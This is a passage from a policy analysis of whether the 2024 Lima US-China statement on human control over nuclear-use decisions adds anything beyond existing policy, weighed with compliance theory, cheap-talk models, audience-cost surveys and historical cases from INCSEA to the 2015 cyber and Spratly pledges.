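Breaking a non-binding promise can also be politically damaging. Bradley and colleagues point out that states often keep both binding and non-binding agreements out of self-interest, concern for their reputation or hope that the other side will do the same. A leader who breaks a public promise may also face a political penalty at home or abroad, known as an audience cost. Officials nevertheless tend to take binding agreements more seriously. An official at the US nuclear regulator said that her office generally preferred binding agreements for sharing information because the binding form "provides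 greater emphasis on the commitment."

Making the statement legally binding would not make the promise itself more demanding. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) treats legal form and substance as separate choices and notes that some agreements simply confirm what states already do. A ratified treaty with the Lima wording would oblige both countries to keep a human in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but, on the narrow reading, would still let them use AI for warning, targeting and advice. A government that wants more from the promise should therefore probably try to widen what it covers before making it binding.

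## Whether a promise to keep existing policy adds anything

In Lima, Biden promised less than the United States had already promised unilaterally in 2022, and Xi promised something China was apparently already doing. Both made restating commitments, which are promises to do what a state already does or already says it will do. Sceptics think such promises are worth very little. They can cite research on why states keep their agreements and a theory of when to believe a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making.

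### Why a good record proves little

By the early 1990s, several political scientists and lawyers had noticed that states keep most of their international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that punishment matters little, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but rejected these conclusions in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*

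They compare states to school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

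Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each side more to gain by cheating. In their model of a trade deal between two countries, a 5% tariff cut holds if each side would respond to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

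Arms control partly fits this account. The SALT agreements of the 1970s allowed much of the growth that Washington and Moscow were already planning for their arsenals. But some later treaties required far deeper cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but argue that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what the two countries would have done without the treaties. That is a fair point, though it also makes their theory harder to test against the cases that seem to fit it least.

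By their standard, the Lima statement is about as shallow as an agreement can be, because neither country was known to be planning to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If neither ever does, the promise may not be the reason.

### A numerical example

Suppose a state's gain from automating the launch of its nuclear weapons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, depending on its technology and how threatened it feels. Existing obstacles, such as the fear of accidents and officers' reluctance to give up authority, have a combined weight of 80 on the same scale. The state automates only if the gain exceeds 80, which has a 20% chance of happening.

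The state now promises not to automate. Breaking the promise would bring a further loss of 5 from embarrassment and reduced trust, so the state automates only when the gain exceeds 85, or 15% of the time. It would have held back 80% of the time without the promise, so the promise raises that rate by only 5 percentage points. Observers who see 85% compliance may still call the promise a success.

The same 5 points look larger in relative terms, because they cut the risk of automation by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. In the table, the penalty for breaking the promise is always 5, and only the existing obstacles vary.

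| Existing obstacles | Compliance observers see | Points due to the promise | Share of automation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 5 | 6% |
| 80 | 85% | 5 | 25% |
| 95 | 100% | 5 | All of it |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | There was none to prevent |

The state never automates in either of the last two rows. The promise prevented automation in only one of them, but an outsider who saw only the state's behaviour could not tell which.

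A single state's behaviour is also very weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the promise raises the chance of restraint from 80% to 85% and that it adds nothing. If the state then holds back, the analyst should raise the probability that the promise works from 50% to only about 51.5% (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.80)). Neither the United States nor China is known to have broken the Lima promise, and that should raise anyone's confidence that it works by roughly the same small amount.

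The example also depends on how often the gain falls between 80 and 85, the only range in which the promise matters. If the gain never rose above 50, the promise would change nothing. If faster missiles often pushed the gain just above 80, the promise would prevent more than the example suggests.

### When talk is cheap

The sceptic can object that the extra cost of 5 is an assumption. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making or falsifying it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such statements can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and both care about the listener's response. If their interests differ, the speaker reveals at most a range in which the truth lies.

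In this example, the same state has a gain from automation between 0 and 100. Its rival does not know the gain but wants to take precautions equal to it, such as 30 units for a gain of 30. The state wants the rival to take 10 units fewer than the gain. If the rival believed exact figures from the state, the state would understate its gain, so the rival has no reason to believe them.

In a simple version of the model, the state can credibly reveal only whether its gain is below or above 70. The rival takes 35 units of precautions if it hears "below 70" and 85 if it hears "above 70", the middle of each range. A state with a gain of exactly 70 would like the rival to take 60 units. Since 35 and 85 are equally far from 60, that state does not care which answer it gives, and a state with any other gain does best by telling the truth. If the gap between what the two sides want grows from 10 units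 to 25 or more, the rival learns nothing from what the state says.

No government would announce that it is strongly tempted to automate its nuclear weapons, but refusing to promise human control might give that impression. Washington could therefore infer from the Lima statement, at most, that China was not among the most tempted states.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but talk is useless if their interests are exactly opposed. How much the United States and China can learn from each other's promise therefore depends largely on how far their interests overlap. In peacetime, both countries probably want neither side to automate nuclear launches. Their interests could diverge in a crisis, when one of them might find the threat of an automatic launch useful, and the other would then learn less from the promise.

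### What a restatement could change

Two governments that would both prefer not to automate their weapons may still do so if each is unsure about the other. Suppose each values the outcome at 4 if neither automates, 0 if only the other does, and 3 if it automates its own weapons, whatever the other does. Each will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will automate is below one in four, the point at which holding back is worth the same on average as automating (4 × 0.75 = 3). If a statement lowers Washington's estimate of that chance from 30% to 20%, Washington will hold back. Beijing then has less reason to automate out of fear of Washington, which in turn reassures Washington.

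A public statement by both leaders is useful here because it creates common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's policy, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Two private policies cannot do that, even if identical. But the example works only because a state that automates gets a payoff of 3 whatever its rival does. If it did better when its rival held back, it would have a reason to promise restraint and automate anyway, and the rival would again have no reason to believe the promise.

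Unlike a restatement of today's policy, the promise extends into the future. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the status quo or the trend to estimate what a state would have done without an agreement. For China, the trend may matter more. If China moves towards launching on warning, its leaders will have less time to decide and perhaps more reason to automate. The same promise would then be harder for China to keep than it was in 2024.

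Officials could also use the promise in arguments within their own governments. An American officer who objects to an automated launch system can already cite the 2022 policy. If the system's supporters reply that China will build one anyway, the officer can point to the Lima statement, in which China also endorsed human control. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, mention mobilizing domestic interest groups as one way scholars think agreements influence policy. It is hard to know whether anyone has used the Lima statement like this, because such arguments usually take place in secret.

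Sullivan hoped the statement would lead to something more, and later events give that hope some support. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that after Xi visited the White House in September 2026, China's readout affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which echoes the Lima sentence. The American readout announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

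However, the two meetings were nearly two years apart and took place under different US presidents, so Lima may have contributed little to the second. The 2026 arrangements also have no means of enforcement or verification, so Lonergan regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Downs and colleagues expect deeper agreements to need more enforcement. When countries agreed on more demanding trade rules in the 1990s, for example, they also made it easier to punish violations. Starting somewhere may be good advice, but a series of unenforced promises could stop once one side could gain by cheating.

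### What surveys say about broken promises

Most promises fall somewhere between pure cheap talk and fully checkable claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two extremes and says that, between them, lying costs the speaker something. Audience costs are one such cost. Political scientists have tried to measure them with survey experiments that describe an imaginary situation, randomly vary what the leader has said or done, and compare people's reactions.

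*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used this method to provide the first direct evidence that citizens disapprove of leaders who make a threat and then back down. The disapproval appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew as the leader escalated further. According to a summary of Tomz's research in the grant database Grantome, politicians also expect voters to punish them for backing down, which suggests that the prospect could influence a leader in advance.

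An audience cost can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others that the leader made no threat. The share who thought the leader's own citizens would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points if the country was a democracy and 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

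However, a threat to act differs from a promise to refrain. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public that values consistency should punish leaders for breaking either. Climate pledges are a closer comparison because they are peaceful promises that governments make about their own conduct.

Tingley and Tomz surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018. Some read a scenario in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%, while others read that it had refused to join. Both groups then chose among cutting emissions by 25%, cutting them by 10%, and doing nothing. The larger cut would cost a household $32 a month, and the smaller one $10. In a later experiment with 1,248 people, the pledge was for 10% or 30%.

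| US pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no cut | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

The 25% pledge raised support for the promised cut by 14 points when the alternative was doing nothing and by 29 points when it was the cheaper policy. Among Republicans, the group least keen on the cut, support rose by 19 points in the first comparison. These are large effects for an agreement without penalties. But survey respondents in the pledge group were told which options would honour the pledge and which would violate it, and few voters would get such a clear explanation if the Pentagon bought new launch software.

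Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?* gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. In an experiment on trade agreements, only people with no opinion about trade policy reacted much to a broken agreement. The others cared about the policy itself. Most people presumably have a firm opinion about letting a machine start a nuclear war, and they would be furious with a president who allowed it, whether or not Biden had promised anything in Lima. In the numerical example, the 80 assigned to the obstacles already includes their anger.

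The evidence is mixed on whether a state would suffer more for breaking a promise that is legally binding. In Tomz's experiments, putting a commitment into law changed people's preferences and beliefs, according to the Grantome summary. But in experiments on attitudes to torture, whether a rule was binding made little difference, while precise wording and enforcement by a third party mattered more. Tingley and Tomz told only some of their participants that the Paris Agreement was voluntary, and this made no difference either. If these results apply to nuclear promises, the Lima statement is weakened more by being vague than by being non-binding.

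### Whether Xi would pay a price

Chilton and Linos explain in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* that many theories of why states obey international law depend on voters who care whether their leaders keep commitments. Those theories apply poorly to China, where citizens cannot vote Xi out of office, but public opinion may still matter there.

*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021) reports survey experiments in China about leaders who back down from public threats and commitments. Takei and colleagues cite it among several studies suggesting that audience costs exist in dictatorships. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* found in two further experiments that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction in territorial disputes if their government had explicitly threatened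 force. But they approved of vague threats that turned out to be empty. If promises work the same way, a government can win approval with a vague promise and lose little by breaking it.

These experiments tested situations very different from nuclear command. Territorial disputes arouse national pride and appear in the news, but few Chinese citizens will ever hear how their country's warning system works, and the state has great influence over what they read about it. Xi's more important audience is probably the party and the armed forces, and surveys of the public don't measure how either would react.

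Tingley and Tomz point out that a state that breaks a voluntary agreement may also struggle to get other governments to join it in later ones. This risk does not depend on elections, so it could restrain China as much as the United States. But it arises only if other governments discover the breach, and a state that had automated its launch system to survive a surprise attack might well keep that secret.

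### What China's long reluctance shows

The United States needed more than a year to get this promise from China. An empty promise should be easy to make, so the delay is evidence that China saw some disadvantage in agreeing. The important question for the United States is whether that disadvantage would have been greater if China had planned to automate control of its nuclear weapons.

Suppose Washington had put the chance of such a plan at 20%, and China would make the promise 90% of the time without a plan and 60% with one. Hearing the promise should lower Washington's estimate to about 14% (0.12 ÷ 0.84). If China were equally likely to make the promise either way, the estimate should stay at 20%, however hard the negotiations had been.

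Most of the suggested reasons for China's reluctance belong to the second case. Diverging from Russia, or giving up a protest against American chip controls, would have hurt China equally whatever it planned to do with its nuclear weapons. The exception is Tong Zhao's suggestion that China was wary of limiting its future options, since a government that expects to use those options loses more by giving them up. If he is right, Xi's agreement gave some information about China's plans.

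China may also have held out because Washington so obviously wanted the statement. If American officials publicly ask for the same statement year after year, China can demand something in return for it, even if it is worthless in itself. The delay would then show only how much the Biden administration valued the statement.

### How an empty promise can do harm

A useless promise wastes some officials' time, but a promise can do more damage if it makes the rival state less careful. Suppose that 10 of the 80 points of obstacles in the numerical example come from the rival's spying and awkward questions. If the rival stops both because of the promise, the obstacles fall to 70. The promise itself adds 5, bringing the total to 75, so the state automates 25% of the time instead of 20%. A promise makes things worse whenever it weakens the existing obstacles by more than it adds.

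There is little sign that the Lima statement made anyone complacent. Two years later, Lonergan still lists AI's role in nuclear decisions among the two countries' main shared concerns. The statement may be too modest to have that effect, which is a point in favour of modest statements.

Leaders can also get credit for a promise that changes nothing. Such a promise can displace a more useful one, because presidents meet rarely and their staff can prepare only a few agreements for each summit. American officials spent a year on the nuclear sentence, when they could have pressed harder for something else, such as the missile-launch notifications and crisis hotline that China had ignored.

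People may take a promise about one thing as permission for everything it leaves out. If leaders affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a contractor selling software that picks nuclear targets can argue that the leaders could have objected to such software and did not. In Lima, the two leaders also called for prudence and responsibility in military AI generally, which weakens the argument a little. A future statement could address it directly by adding that leaving a use out does not mean approving it.

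The last danger is that an easy promise replaces a harder one. Downs and colleagues describe how, to reach consensus on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments removed every meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. The climate experiments show how this could happen with public opinion. When people compared a 25% cut in emissions with a 10% cut, a pledge to cut them by 10% reduced support for the 25% cut from 36% to 28%, because it made the smaller cut look good enough.

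But the same pledge raised support for the 25% cut from 64% to 76% when the alternative was to do nothing. So a weak promise reduces support for a stronger one when the two are alternatives, but increases it when the alternative to the stronger one is inaction. In November 2024 the alternative was probably inaction, because China had refused the longer formula on human control only two months earlier. A government that could get a more demanding promise today would have more reason to worry about settling for the Lima wording again.

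### Questions to ask of a restatement

The table lists six questions for judging a promise to continue existing policy and applies them to the Lima statement. Such a promise can be useful without a "yes" to all six.

| Question | Lima statement |
|---|---|
| Did the other side learn anything new? | Washington learned a little about China; Beijing had known the American policy since 2022 |
| Could either government come to want to break it? | Yes, in a crisis or if warning times shrink |
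| Would a government that planned to break it have been less willing to make it? | Perhaps slightly |
| Would anyone discover a breach and make the government pay for it? | Discovery is doubtful; the price at home and abroad is uncertain |
| Have both sides stayed as watchful as before? | Apparently |
| Did the leaders agree on a harder next step? | No, though wider talks on AI followed in 2026 |

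The second question matters most. If neither government would want to break the promise, it can calm fears but cannot prevent anything, however good the answers to the other questions are. Negotiators can improve a restatement of existing policy by working out when each side would be most tempted to abandon that policy, and saying that the promise covers that case. For nuclear weapons, the temptation would probably be greatest when a leader fears losing contact with the forces. This strengthens the case for saying that a human must decide at the time.

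## What earlier promises between rival leaders achieved

American presidents have made several narrow promises with Soviet, Russian and Chinese leaders, and most are old enough to judge. Lonergan also looks to Cold War confidence-building measures for guidance on the AI arrangements of 2026. The cases can be compared on five points: what the leaders promised, whether they were restating existing policy, whether the other side could check compliance, what changed afterwards, and how long the promise lasted.

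### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and dangerous encounters between Soviet and American ships and aircraft became more frequent. Captains deliberately bumped rival ships, pilots flew low over their decks, and crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while making close passes of the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, killing all of the bomber's crew.

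The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. China's slow response to American proposals in 2023 and 2024 has a precedent here. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during a summit in Moscow. Unlike the Lima statement, the agreement was legally binding.

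Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists the main rules. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and out of the way of a rival's formation. Neither side could simulate attacks, shine lights on the bridge of a passing ship or perform aerobatics over the other's ships. A year later the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

Part of the agreement restated existing law by requiring commanders to follow the international rules for preventing collisions. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes the agreement as reinforcing existing principles. But both navies also agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other, a practice the collision rules do not cover.

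The two navies could check compliance without inspectors because the crews affected by an incident saw it happen and recorded it in photographs, charts and logs. Each navy sent its complaints to the other's naval attaché well before the yearly review meeting, so the accused side had time to investigate.

The first review, in Washington in May 1973, started badly when an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, his American counterpart, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. This was untrue, and Weinel never understood why he said it, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was, according to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

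The usual evidence that the agreement worked is a fall in the number of incidents. Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. US Navy Secretary John Lehman, who supplied the later figure, credited the agreement for the fall. Pedrozo gives the same two numbers but says the fall took only two years.

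The date matters because new international collision rules took effect in July 1977, and they may have contributed to a fall that took until 1983 but cannot explain one that was complete by 1974. Chai's date is probably more reliable, because Chai names an official and a specific twelve-month period.

The counts have other weaknesses. Governments tend to seek an agreement when a problem is at its worst, so some improvement after the late 1960s was likely anyway. The definition of an incident also varies. Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to *Incidents at Sea*, the Naval Historical Foundation's review of his book. That is about seven a year up to 2016, far below Lehman's 40.

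Particular crises provide better evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then interfered with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested as the agreement prescribed, and the harassment stopped. Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next review.

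The United States changed its behaviour too. In 1983 Lehman said that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Most of these accounts come from American officers and officials who ran the agreement and were proud of it, but they describe specific changes that followed specific complaints, which is better evidence than supporters of most political promises can offer.

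The review meetings nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around a single American ship, the *Harlan County*. Two more incidents followed, and American admirals considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union might then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and said the review was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow, where its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but it declined the more lavish entertainment.

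One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement for political reasons, because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart. The navy therefore had its own reason to protect the agreement when relations between the governments were poor, which helps to explain why it lasted.

Dangerous behaviour continued under the agreement. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and in 2016 a Russian fighter performed a barrel roll around an American reconnaissance aircraft. But the two navies were still holding reviews in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). Neither country had withdrawn by the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in 2022, though the war in Ukraine ruled out any celebration.

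### The 1985 sentence and the 1991 withdrawals

The nearest precedent in form for the Lima statement is one sentence from the joint statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued in Geneva in November 1985: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan had already been saying this for several years. Neither government could check it, because it expressed a belief and did not commit anyone to a particular action.

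Two years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors to verify it. This is the most hopeful precedent for Sullivan's argument that one has to start somewhere. But negotiations on those missiles had begun before the Geneva summit, and Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to cut military spending. The sentence may have made the later talks easier without being necessary to them.

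In January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats. A government can evidently keep endorsing the statement while using the fear of nuclear war to pressure other countries.

The 1991 withdrawals required much more of both sides. On 27 September George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea) and destroy many of them. He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts in January 1992.

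Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls the 1991 promises politically binding but not verifiable. They required a change in practice, since both countries had thousands of the weapons they covered in service. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time. That figure covers all types of nuclear weapon, so the 1991 promises may explain only part of the fall.

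A sceptic like Downs would ask what the two countries would have done anyway. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and Moscow worried about losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, say Washington acted for very similar reasons. Both governments therefore wanted these weapons out of dangerous places, and neither had much to gain by cheating. The exchange probably still helped, because Gorbachev could defend his cuts at home more easily after Bush had made the first move.

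Neither side has a perfect record. The United States kept many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage and did not decide to retire them until 2010. American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out some of its promises, but without inspections nobody could verify whether it had. In 2023 Russia said it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, three decades after withdrawing such weapons from the country.

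### Missiles aimed at nobody, 1994 and 1998

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other by the end of May. Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin made a similar promise in Beijing in June 1998. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the agreement with China would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch.

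Detargeting has a real benefit, but a smaller one than Clinton claimed. A missile with no target in its guidance computer can still be launched by mistake, and detargeting only affects where it would land. It also has little effect on a deliberate attack. Experts in a news report republished by the Federation of American Scientists (1998) called detargeting essentially symbolic because crews could restore the targets within minutes.

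These promises changed a setting inside the missiles but not the war plans. The countries could not see each other's settings, so no outsider can say whether all three kept their word or for how long. Clinton still got political credit and told Americans more than once that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children.

The 1998 detargeting promise also took the place of a more demanding one. China wanted the United States to join it in promising not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States had always refused such pledges, partly because it considered them meaningless and impossible to verify. Before the summit, a senior official said it would not change its doctrine for China. It then agreed to detargeting, which critics also considered impossible to verify.

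Like detargeting, the Lima statement concerns an arrangement inside a nuclear force that a rival cannot see. The statement may be harder to undo, because restoring a target takes minutes, whereas building and testing an automatic launch system would take years and involve many people. But if a country already uses software that recommends a launch and can transmit an order, letting that software act by itself might be a small technical change.

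### Commercial cyber theft, 2015

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Obama promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to gain a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both governments expected to continue. They also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and held three rounds before Obama left office.

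On paper, both sides were restating existing policy. The United States said it did not steal secrets for American companies, and China denied stealing secrets at all. In 2013 a Chinese spokesperson had dismissed the Pentagon's accusations as groundless. But if those accusations were true, China was promising a large change in behaviour. A promise that looks like a restatement can therefore require a lot of a state that has given a false account of its own conduct.

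Xi made the promise under pressure. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, describes how that pressure built up. In February 2013 the company's researchers publicly traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged employees of a foreign government with commercial cyber espionage. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama said he was preparing measures to show that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

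FireEye then tried to assess whether the promise had worked. It reviewed activity from early 2013 to May 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organizations and 80 in 25 other countries.

FireEye's chart of monthly activity shows more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reports that breaches by the Chinese groups had fallen by 90% in two years. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of its analysts told FCW that it had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but the two counts are not directly comparable because a group can be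 tracked without being caught inside a company's network.

Reuters reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise, but the decline in hacking had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made that promise. FireEye noticed a further drop in the weeks before his visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The promise could easily get too much credit. Suppose intrusions fell by about 9% every month from June 2014 to June 2016 for reasons unrelated to it. They would be down about 76% by September 2015, when Xi made the promise, and 90% by June 2016. Over those last nine months, they would fall by more than half of what remained, so anyone who compared only those months with September 2015 would think the promise had worked very well. The real decline was less smooth, and we can't tell from the counts whether it would have continued or stopped in late 2015 without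 the promise.

FireEye suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and putting their hacking units under central control. His anti-corruption campaign also punished officials who used state resources for private ends, which may have included soldiers who hacked companies for money on the side. Either change could have reduced intrusions even if Xi did not intend to give up commercial theft.

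The American indictments came in May 2014, just before the decline in attacks began. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, emphasized the indictments when he discussed the decline. The timing supports him, although his own department had brought the charges. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned against treating FireEye's report as proof that the agreement was working.

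Theft may also have fallen less than the counts did. The chart shows the intrusions active in each month, so hackers who stayed inside a network for a year would presumably appear twelve times. If companies became quicker at finding intruders after the publicity of 2013, the monthly figures would fall even with the same number of break-ins. FireEye also saw only part of the activity, mostly through its own customers and investigations, so it could have mistaken a group that had become better at hiding for one that had stopped.

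Some hackers may have chosen different victims. One group that had broken into several American organizations up to 2014 appeared to stop attacking them afterwards, but it compromised organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. It continued to use American servers, probably as a base for these attacks. Another group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States until June 2016 with the same tools.

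Violations were hard to prove because the promise's wording made them depend on who the stolen data was for, and an investigator who finds a break-in usually cannot tell where the data ends up. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye did not see the groups take any data. At an American technology company, hackers gathered files on navigation software, apparently to copy them. Because both armies and businesses use such software, the hackers' purpose was unclear. If they wanted the files for the Chinese military, they were not breaking the promise, but if they passed them to a Chinese company, they probably were.

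The effect of the promise is especially hard to separate from that of the threat of sanctions. China may have both cut back and made the promise to avoid sanctions, in which case the promise did not cause the restraint. But the promise may have made the threat more effective by specifying exactly what China had to do to avoid punishment. It also allowed Xi to change course without admitting that China had done anything wrong.

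American officials later concluded that the theft had continued or resumed. In November 2018 the office of the US Trade Representative reported that China was still stealing commercial secrets through hacking. The next month the Justice Department charged two men over a hacking campaign that it linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this activity violated China's 2015 commitment, and China denied the charges. According to the indictment, the campaign had run from 2006 to 2018, so at least one group may never have stopped. Some analysts think much of the hacking had moved from the army to the ministry, whose hackers were harder to detect.

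On the more generous view, the promise lasted two or three years. By the time of the 2018 charges, the United States had already put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft. The tariffs cannot explain earlier violations, but they gave China less reason to stop, since a threat of punishment restrains a state less once it expects to be punished whatever it does.

### The Spratly Islands, 2015

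Xi made another public commitment the same day. China was building artificial islands in the Spratlys, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. Standing beside Obama, Xi said China "does not intend to pursue militarization" there.

Xi's remark restated China's public position. In August 2014 China had rejected a proposal by the United States and the Philippines to freeze island-building, according to FireEye's background on Chinese security policy. The next month a Chinese spokesperson said the construction was mainly meant to improve living conditions on the islands. Obama promised nothing in return for Xi's remark, which described an intention without defining "militarization".

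Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could check what China did on the islands. By the end of 2016 a Washington think tank had published pictures of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns there, and in 2018 American officials said that China had installed missiles. Chinese officials replied that a country could put defensive equipment on its own territory. As the Americans interpreted Xi's words, China abided by them for little more than a year.

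The United States protested and sailed warships near the islands. In 2018 it disinvited China from a large naval exercise, and in 2020 it restricted exports to companies that had helped build the islands. By then the runways and missile shelters were finished, and China was unlikely to give them up over penalties of this size.

Xi made both commitments on the same day to the same president, so they are useful to compare. His promise on cyber theft came with a threat of sanctions, a matching American promise and regular talks, and commercial hacking fell for a time. His promise on the islands came with none of these measures, and China put weapons there. But China may also have wanted the islands more than it wanted stolen designs. It could reduce hacking for two years and start again, whereas leaving the islands unarmed would have meant giving up much of their military value.

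### What the lasting promises had in common

The table puts the five questions to all six cases, treating the two promises about targeting as one.

| Promise | Restated existing policy? | Could the other side check? | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous behaviour at sea, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Serious incidents fell from over 100 a year to about 40 | At least fifty years |
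| Nuclear war cannot be won, 1985 | Yes, for the United States | No | Nothing directly; a missile treaty followed in 1987 | Leaders still repeat it |
| Withdraw tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | No | Hardly | US stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994 | Largely kept for decades, with doubts about Russia |
| Do not target each other, 1994 and 1998 | No, but war plans stayed the same | No | Nothing visible | Unknown |
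| No commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Only on paper | Partly | Intrusions fell by about 90% in two years, starting before the promise | Two or three years at most |
| No militarization of the Spratlys, 2015 | Yes | Yes | China armed the islands | About a year |

The 1972 agreement has the best record among the promises that at least one side was tempted to break. Its yearly review served as a standing working body, and it covered conduct that the other side could see. The penalty was also credible, because a navy that resumed the harassment could expect the same treatment of its own expensive ships. The cyber promise was backed by regular talks and a serious threat, but violations were hard to identify and the threat lost much of its force after a few years.

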